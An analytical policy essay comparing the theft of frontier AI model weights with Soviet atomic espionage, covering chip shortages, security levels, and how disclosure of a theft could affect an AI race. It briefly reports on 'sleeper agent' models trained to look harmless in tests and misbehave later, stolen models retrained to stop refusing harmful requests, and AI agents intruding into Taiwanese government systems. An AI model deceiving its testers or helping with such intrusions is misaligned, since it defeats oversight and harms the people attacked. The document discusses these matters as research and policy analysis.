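Producing a model's weights takes huge amounts of computing power and data, as well as methods that developers have refined over years. In a report on protecting weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited estimates that training had cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so GPT-4's training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are now old, but a thief today would still avoid the cost of training and pay only to run the stolen model.

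The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, though RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights. In the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out that the developer can't monitor how anyone uses a stolen model, and that the thief can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

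Stolen weights are easier to check than a stolen bomb design. Soviet physicists redid much of the American work because a false design could have wasted a year's plutonium. A thief with a stolen model can give it difficult problems and see at once whether it solves them. But this would not rule out a trap, because a developer could in principle train its own model to appear harmless in tests and misbehave later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, mentions experimental "sleeper agent" models that behave this way. Beria was suspicious of his British sources, and a government as suspicious as he was might keep a stolen model away from its most sensitive work.

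Model weights are much harder to carry away than a bomb design. Fuchs could keep the main features of the bomb in his head, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which RAND expected to make copying easier to detect or prevent. If a company limited the connection to one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes would take 23 days. But an employee with full access to the weights could copy the whole model without understanding it or knowing how it was trained, whereas David Greenglass could pass on only the parts of the bomb he had seen.

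### Scarce uranium and scarce chips

In the 1940s the United States tried to slow the Soviet Union by controlling uranium ore as well as information. It now restricts China's access to advanced chips. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI.

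Epoch AI's other estimates are broadly consistent with this. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had by then brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about 3 per cent of the world total. Together these come to a little over 8 per cent. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

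A Chinese estimate is much higher. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September that China had 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent (Li 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Wu seems to have been counting computers of all kinds, so Epoch AI's figures are a better guide to computing capacity for AI.

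Even the lower figures leave China with more than enough chips to run a stolen model. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in operation. Each chip has 128 gigabytes of memory. If the stolen model took up two terabytes, the chips could hold at most about 6,700 copies. The real number would be lower because a running model needs extra memory, but each copy can serve many users at once. The data centre has only 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one.

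Chinese chips are also less of a handicap for running a model than for training one. How fast a model writes an answer depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. Epoch AI found that the Ascend 950DT, a Huawei chip due in late 2026, could do about half as much arithmetic as an H100 but had similar memory speed. Training a frontier model, by contrast, keeps tens of thousands of chips calculating together for long periods. Chinese-made chips had passed half of China's AI chip market by July, but Nvidia chips still dominated frontier training, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

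In both cases, stolen information can make controls on materials less effective. The implosion design let the Soviet Union make a bomb from plutonium instead of scarce enriched uranium. Stolen weights would let China skip training the model, the stage at which its chip shortage hurts most. The shortage would still limit how many copies of the model China could run and how quickly it could train a successor.

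But the two materials limit their users differently. A country cannot build even one bomb without a minimum amount of plutonium, but it can still run half as many copies of a model with half the chips it wants. Plutonium is also used up when a bomb explodes, whereas chips can run one model after another for years. Unlike Soviet uranium, however, a stock of chips loses value as the rest of the world adds more. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was doubling every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at that rate and China added nothing, its 10 per cent share would halve in nine months.

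The shortage of chips may also last longer than the shortage of uranium did. The Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946 and could put people to work mining them. China has to make advanced chips without the best foreign equipment, and it is short of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, the figure might stay at about 1 per cent through 2028.

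China has other sources of chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* criticises the decision, arguing that Huawei cannot catch up and that the controls should stay. But by the time Nvidia won permission, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), so part of the shortage is China's own choice.

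All these figures warrant caution, because General Groves and the CIA both expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back for longer than it did. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

### Weights, methods and the argument about scale

Espionage should arguably matter less for AI than it did for the bomb if the scaling hypothesis is true, meaning that developers can reach far more powerful AI mainly by training larger models with present methods. The leader would then be ahead because it has more chips and is willing to spend more, neither of which a spy can steal, and no stolen idea would be worth as much as the principle of implosion was. Spying would be much more valuable if progress came instead from a few simple insights, because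 those are the easiest secrets to pass on.

Even a project that relies on scale needs practical knowledge, such as how to select data and keep a huge training run from failing. Spies could pass on some of this, but they would find it harder to pass on researchers' judgement about which experiments are worth trying, because people learn that judgement mostly by working together. A rival might have to recruit the researchers themselves.

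The argument is reasonable for ideas and methods, but it does not cover the theft of weights. The leader has already done the training, and the weights contain the result. The more a model's abilities depend on scale, the more computation a thief avoids by copying it. The scaling hypothesis therefore implies that stolen weights are more valuable, even though it makes stolen methods less so.

A thief that wants a better model than the one it stole has to do its own training, so its shortage of chips becomes a problem again. The weights show how the model is put together, but they do not include the training data or a record of how the developer trained it and which experiments failed. That record could be more useful than the weights for building the next model.

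Design information may also be easier to steal than weights. RAND noted that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and that many more people need to know it than need to copy the weights. According to The Cipher Brief, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its AI designs. A spy who reached a company's weights would probably have a good chance of finding documents about its methods too.

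Still, a stolen model can help build its successor, which a stolen bomb could not. The thief could train it further, or use it to write training data or carry out research. They could also distil it into smaller models without needing fake accounts or facing limits on the number of questions. The Cipher Brief warned that Chinese developers could use distillation to get round the chip controls, since smaller models need fewer chips. The thief might also learn some of the missing methods by questioning a model trained on its developer's internal documents.

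How much this would speed up the thief's research depends partly on how many chips the thief has. A model that suggests a hundred promising experiments is of limited use to a laboratory with enough chips to run only ten. Stolen weights would help most with work that needs little computing power, such as writing software.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model is useful until the thief could build one as good, and how long that takes depends on how far behind the thief was at the start. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. TIME cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese language models have been 7 months behind on average. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the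 crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to 9 months.

Other reports make the gap sound negligible. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These are differences in performance rather than in time, which the other estimates measure. A model can score almost as well as its rival and still be months behind, especially on tests that are easy for both.

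Suppose, for illustration, that a thief is 8 months behind the leader when it steals the leader's best model, and that it can run the model but learn nothing from it. If the thief's own programme advances as fast as the leader's, its models will match the stolen one after 8 months. If it advances at half that pace, this will take 16 months. In general, the time needed to match the stolen model is the gap divided by the thief's pace relative to the leader's.

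| Gap at the time of the theft | Thief keeps the leader's pace | Thief moves at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 months | 14 months |
| 8 months (the invented case, and CAISI's estimate) | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months (the top of Ahmed's range) | 9 months | 18 months |

The stolen model's advantage also shrinks steadily during this time. In the 8-month case at equal pace, it is worth 8 months of progress on the day of the theft but 4 months halfway through. The slower pace is quite possible, since Moonshot AI expected much longer gaps between its releases if it lost access to computing power abroad.

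The gain lasts longer if the stolen model speeds up the thief's research. Suppose it makes the thief's programme advance one and a half times as fast as the leader's until the thief's own models match the stolen one, which takes five and a third months instead of eight. The leader advances by five and a third months in that time, so the thief is now that far behind instead of eight months. If both then advance at the same pace, the thief keeps its gain of two and two-thirds months after the stolen model is obsolete. The speed-up figure is invented, and the real one could be much smaller because the leader's researchers already use the same model or a better one.

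Nevo said in 2024 that stealing models might give an attacker "years of advantage". In this example, a thief 8 months behind would gain two years only if its own programme moved at a third of the leader's pace, or if it kept stealing newer models. A country with no serious AI programme could gain much more than China, if it had the chips.

Nevo was more worried about harmful uses, where the leader's later progress may not matter. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. A model is likely to lose its value for computer attacks sooner, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the weaknesses it exploits. The Soviet bomb was closer to the biological weapons case, since better American bombs did not make it less able to destroy a city.

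### Public and unreleased models

CAISI compared publicly released models. American companies also have newer models that they are still testing or use only internally, and The Cipher Brief argued that these would be more valuable to steal. If the leader's best unreleased model were 4 months ahead of its best public one (another invented figure), a thief 8 months behind the public frontier would skip 12 months of work at the leader's pace by stealing it, or 24 months at half that pace. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the gap between the two countries' best models could be smaller or larger than CAISI's figure.

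A thief would gain less from stealing a released model than an unreleased one. Chinese companies already reach American models through resellers and false accounts, so they can use most of a released model's abilities without stealing it. Having the weights would free them from the developer's monitoring, safeguards and threats to close their accounts. An intelligence agency might value the privacy most, since it could use the model without showing an American company what it was working on. Stealing an unreleased model would also give the thief abilities it could not buy.

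### Who could steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at AI companies, and identified 38 ways someone might steal weights. The methods ranged from guessing passwords and bribing employees to reading information from a computer's electrical emissions. RAND then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

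| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

The fifth level matters here because a frontier model would probably be a top-priority target for China. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the government's national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

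They agreed much more about the danger from insiders. In the podcast, Nevo asked Rodriguez to imagine a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is then only 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

This leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them would leak the weights. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and it uses 98 per cent as an example rather than a measured rate. But it shows why RAND emphasized reducing the number of people with access. At Los Alamos, two physicists among thousands of workers each gave the Soviets the implosion design.

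AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* returned to the question in April 2025, amid calls for a Manhattan Project for AI. It described state hacking organisations of more than a thousand people that could combine computer attacks with recruiting employees and tampering with hardware over several years. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was still no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

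Nevo also thought the fifth level would be less disruptive than it sounds. Most of an AI company's staff do not need to read the full weights, so only small groups would have to work in strict isolation. Everyone else could use the model through software that does not let them copy it. An unreleased model should be easier to protect this way than a public one, because it does not serve millions of outside users. But a company that relies on such a model for its own research must still connect it to many employees and programs, and each connection gives a thief a possible way in.

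## What disclosure does: the atomic revelations and a revealed theft of weights compared

Truman's announcement of the Soviet atomic test and the British arrest of Klaus Fuchs changed what other people knew, but gave the Soviet Union no new weapon. American officials began arguing over the hydrogen bomb once they knew about the test, and the news about Fuchs helped turn a feasibility study into an all-out programme. A state that had stolen a frontier model would also have it before the theft was revealed, so the effect of the news would depend on how the victim's government, companies and allies reacted.

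Eight features of the atomic case shaped the American reaction, and only some of them would recur.

| Feature | 1949 and 1950 | A revealed theft of weights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the news | The test, then the theft | Possibly the theft alone | Partly holds |
| Proof | Fallout, then a confession | Computer logs and secret intelligence | Fails |
| Protection of sources | Decrypted cables stayed secret until 1995 | Agencies would hide how they knew | Holds |
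| Next step | A hydrogen bomb awaiting approval | Models already in training | Partly holds |
| Decision-maker | One president | Several companies and a government | Fails |
| Guesses about the rival | Generals feared a Soviet lead | Officials could not see what the thief did with the model | Holds |
| Advisers who urged restraint | Oppenheimer lost his clearance | Critics accuse them of helping China | Partly holds |
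| Allies and foreign-born researchers | Talks with Britain stopped, and Qian Xuesen left | Vetting could exclude many researchers | Partly holds |

### What came out, and how anyone could prove it

Americans learned in September 1949 that the Soviets had a bomb, and four months later that spies had supplied much of the design. In disputes over Chinese AI, the capability has also become known before the alleged copying. Many commentators called DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 a Sputnik moment for American AI, after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and American developers made their detailed accusations of copying a year later, as Just Security recounts. The interval was much shorter for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that in less than two weeks, Moonshot released the model, the White House accused the company of secretly distilling Anthropic's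 Fable 5, and much of the industry defended open models.

A theft of weights might not follow this pattern. A monitoring system might catch the copying before the thief had used the model, and an intelligence agency might never publicly show what it had taken. Americans would then hear of a theft without a demonstration like Joe-1. But the company would know exactly how good its stolen model was, whereas in 1950 nobody in Washington knew that the hydrogen bomb design Fuchs had passed on was useless.

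Proof of a weights theft would be much weaker than the proof of the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Winds carried radioactive debris from the test across the Northern Hemisphere, where the US Air Force, the US Navy and the British could each collect it. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and most of the traces are in the victim's computer logs, which outsiders cannot inspect and a skilled intruder may be able to alter.

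Investigators can prove an attack happened without knowing who was behind it. In July 2026 AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Lee writes that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name its source, and that the Israeli firm that analysed the attack could not tell which model the attackers had used.

Fuchs's confession in 1950 settled whether atomic secrets had been stolen. An employee who copied weights might confess too, but hackers working from China would have little reason to. Without a confession, the public would have to trust the American government and the company that had lost the model, while China denied everything. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson doubted the Soviet atomic test despite chemical evidence, and computer logs would probably persuade fewer people than that evidence did.

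### The pull towards secrecy

American officials valued the decrypted Soviet cables so highly that they never used them in court, even against Theodore Hall. If an agency learned from an informant in China or from intercepted messages that weights had been stolen, it might well keep its evidence secret too. The company whose weights were stolen would also have reason to keep quiet, because the news could frighten customers and investors.

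Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly only in outline and give the details to a government agency on request. This makes sense, because a full description would help attackers. But if reports of thefts went only to the agency, a few officials could know about a theft while everyone else argued about Chinese AI without knowing about it. The American public was in this position in the autumn of 1949, before it heard about Fuchs.

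Hiding a theft may only postpone the shock. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games in which players acted out an AI race. Stealing weights or secret methods was among the most common events in every game. Players often stole secretly, and the victims found out late, when the theft threatened to undo everything they had achieved. The report describes such thefts as one of the most likely triggers of a war late in an AI race. Players risk nothing real, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the timing of a disclosure matters as well as its content.

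### The next step and who would take it

When the Fuchs case broke, the United States was studying a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, but had not yet decided to prepare for its production. The case gave Johnson and the Joint Chiefs a reason to ask for that decision. AI companies need no such approval and start training the next model as soon as they have the chips and the methods, so news of a theft could not start a programme that someone was holding back.

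A revealed theft could, however, end some recent acts of restraint. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Both measures are voluntary, so the company could drop them the same day it learned that China had a rival's best model.

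In 1950 Truman could make the decision alone, on the advice of three men, but no one has that power over AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. The companies also disagree. After the Kimi K3 accusation, 77 organisations signed a statement from Nvidia's chief executive supporting open AI, but Anthropic did not.

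AI companies watch each other closely. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a special effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If one company responded to a theft by shortening its safety tests, the others would be under pressure to follow. Truman could have refused the request for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme, but one company's refusal to shorten its tests would not stop the others from shortening theirs.

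### Guesses about what the rival has

In February 1950 two American generals inferred from what Fuchs knew that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one. A theft of weights would invite the same kind of reasoning. The victim would know what the model could do on the day of the theft, but not how many chips the thief had devoted to it, whether the thief had trained it further, or what else was stolen.

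Lohn (2026) told the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that AI companies had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made the companies even more attractive targets. He was referring partly to Anthropic's Mythos, a model then closed to the public, and said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. After a break-in, cautious officials would have to assume the thief had the list of vulnerabilities as well as the model.

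Fear of the unknown already drives much of the American debate. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) found that people worried less about what Chinese models could do than about "the risk of being surprised tomorrow". Anthropic has written that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. A thief could hide a stolen model in the same way.

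Overestimating a rival can be expensive. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses this history to argue that the United States raced because it did not know how far ahead it was. News of a theft would be especially likely to prompt this kind of racing, because the victim would learn the most that the rival could possess but not what the rival had done with it.

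### Advisers, allies and foreign-born researchers

J. Robert Oppenheimer advised against the hydrogen bomb, and people who already doubted his loyalty later held that advice against him. Those who call for slower AI development now face similar suspicion, though critics more often accuse them of helping China by mistake than on purpose. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked Amodei's proposal within days of its publication. A revealed theft would make such attacks more persuasive.

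But the government silenced Oppenheimer by revoking his security clearance, and most people who argue for restraint in AI do not need a clearance to work or speak. Amodei, who runs one of the companies whose pace is in dispute, can publish essays, whereas the General Advisory Committee had to keep quiet while supporters of the hydrogen bomb lobbied. Advocates of restraint would have less of this freedom if the government responded to a theft by making frontier research secret.

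Fuchs's arrest also stopped the atomic talks with Britain and Canada. The United States could build a hydrogen bomb without Britain, but it relies on allies and partners for its AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Washington might share fewer secrets with these partners after a theft, but a complete break would hurt American companies first.

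Foreign-born researchers would be more exposed. An earlier AI Frontiers article cites a count in which nearly half of the top AI researchers came from China, based on where they took their first degrees. The article warns that a secret government project might be unable to complete background checks on many of the people it wanted. The United States could therefore lose many more researchers to strict vetting after a theft than it lost to the loyalty campaign in the 1950s, and some of them might go to China, as Qian Xuesen did. Such vetting would also not have caught Hall, who was born in New York.

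### Whether disclosure would speed up the race

One argument that disclosure would end restraint is based on how close the United States and China are in AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei worried that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", basically nothing would stop either from pressing on. He was not talking about theft, but a theft would narrow the gap, and the Americans would learn this from its disclosure.

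Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out when such knowledge is dangerous. In their model, two states compete to build a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of using the technology without a disaster. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

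P(*i* wins) = e^(*m k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m k*ᵢ) + e^(*m k*ⱼ))

The number *m* measures how much a small lead matters. If *m* is extremely large and each state knows the other's capability, the leader chooses

*s* = gap / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The gap is the difference in capability, and enmity measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. Suppose that both are 0.9. The leader then takes full precautions. If a theft halves the gap to 0.45, the leader's safety falls to 0.5. It still wins, but with an even chance of disaster. A leader that never heard about the theft would have no reason to cut its precautions.

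The result changes when a small lead matters less. States that discover they are far apart in capability then compete less hard, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. In an example with the same enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than secrecy once *m* falls below 6. Nobody knows what value of *m* would describe AI. Disclosure is likely to be dangerous if a lead of a few months could decide everything, and less likely to be if the lead will change hands repeatedly.

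Some experimental evidence also suggests that position in a race affects caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that competition could make participants choose unsafe development even when they bore much of the risk themselves. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict these choices once the analysis accounted for their position and what had happened earlier in the race. A theft would push some American companies back in the race, because any company that trailed the victim would now trail China too.

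Governments might be no more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

The opposing view is that AI companies already move so fast that they have little room to speed up. The United States was making only a modest effort on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, so it had plenty of room to expand to an all-out programme. AI companies are already buying as many chips as they can, and news of a theft would not get them more. Ending Anthropic's delay would gain it six weeks, but Anthropic is using those weeks to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, that is, how reliably it does what its makers intend. The greater danger is therefore that companies would spend less time making models safe, rather than that they would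 train them much faster.

Fear of theft can also slow a company down. Securing its weights was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for delaying its training, although Amodei said there had been no incident and no credible sign of one. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A real theft at one company might lead others to stop and check their own defences, especially if the government required it.

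Disclosure need not end talks with the rival either. On 26 September, 18 days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the announcement followed a three-day summit in Washington. In November, Amodei (2026) applauded the step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The agreement is encouraging, but the agencies had accused companies of copying outputs, and had said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. If a state stole weights, it would be much harder for the two governments to set the matter aside at a summit.

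China's suspicion of American motives is another obstacle. Amodei's September plan proposed a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported China's hostile reply. The Soviet Union had rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 for a similar reason. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that a rival will never think it fair to lock in one country's lead, and that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. On that reasoning, a theft that narrowed the American lead could eventually make an agreement easier, though it would first make both sides angrier.

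A narrower gap might even reduce the danger directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a wide gap is riskier than a narrow one when the two sides are very hostile, because a state that is far behind may gamble on an unsafe technology if it has no other way to win. When the sides are less hostile, the narrow gap is riskier. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes laggards that do not use a risky technology until they catch up, and a theft would help them catch up.

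How the news comes out could matter as much as whether it does. In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability can warn the people who would defend against it, but a competitor may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. The most advanced laboratories therefore keep quiet more often. When laboratories also have a confidential channel for warnings, a public warning makes the competitor speed up much less often. Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they can prompt competitors to speed up.

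Ding did not model theft, but a company that announced one would have the same two audiences. Other companies could look for the same intruders, and competitors would learn that the company had a model worth stealing. Disclosure would keep much of its benefit if the company promptly warned other companies' security staff in confidence, then published an account once they had closed the gaps. The company and its government would still react, and in 1950 the reaction inside the government mattered most.

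### What secrecy would have changed in 1949

Truman could have said nothing about the Soviet test, but silence would have hidden from the Soviets only that the Americans had detected it. Lewis Strauss, who proposed the crash programme, and the Joint Chiefs already knew about the test, and the law required the AEC to tell Senator McMahon's committee. Most of the people who pressed for the hydrogen bomb would therefore have done so anyway, perhaps a little later and without the benefit of press coverage.

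Secrecy about Fuchs would have made even less difference to the March order. Johnson and the Joint Chiefs were alarmed by what he might have told the Soviets, and British and American investigators would have informed them of this even without a public trial. The talks with Britain would also have been in trouble, because the officials who suspended them would still have known about him.

Truman's most useful omission might have been the announcement of his own response, that the United States was working on a hydrogen bomb. Lavrenti Beria put off a new decision on a Soviet hydrogen bomb until Truman made that announcement, and the Soviet order followed within four weeks. If a government revealed a theft of weights and announced a crash programme in the same speech, the programme could provoke the thief in a way that news of the theft alone would not, since the thief already knows about the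 theft.

Keeping a theft secret would probably change more in AI than it would have in 1949, because decisions about AI are spread among companies. A company that has not heard about a theft cannot cut its safety testing in response, but it also cannot look for the same intruders. Voters and legislators would judge AI policy without knowing an important fact. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, according to Hatz, that secrecy can badly damage both deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Secrecy may also fail. Toby Ord, whom Hatz also reviews, concluded from the Soviet spying that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project guarded like Los Alamos.

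### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Some critics reject the whole comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers gives three reasons. AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear technology matters politically mainly as a weapon. No input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips and better methods reduce the need for them. The value of AI also rises gradually with its quality, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

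News that China had stolen weights might cause less of a shock than Joe-1 did. Joe-1 took the Soviet Union from no bombs to one, and even a crude bomb changed its standing, whereas stolen weights would move China forward by some months from an already strong position. AI Frontiers allows for an exception if a future superintelligence gave its creator a lasting advantage, but calls that idea unproven.

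Other critics object to the policies that the comparison encourages. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. It argues that the real competition is over industrial inputs and that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns against repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. An official who equated a stolen model with Joe-1 could repeat it by assuming that the only choices were to win or to lose everything.

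Hatz defends the comparison after reviewing 43 works that use it. She accepts most of the differences, and adds that private companies lead AI development and that no event has united opinion about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. But she finds that writers often use the nuclear case in ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. They take from it a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, examples of what not to do, and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI can also be useful.

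Her defence works better for studying reactions than for designing institutions. An agency's ability to inspect AI as others inspect uranium depends on the technology, while the tendency of frightened officials to overestimate a rival, or to hide how they know about it, depends much more on people and governments, which have changed less since 1950. But we can't tell from one history which reactions are typical. Hatz notes that this history has no direct counterfactual, and that AI is changing so quickly that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change before researchers have finished studying it.
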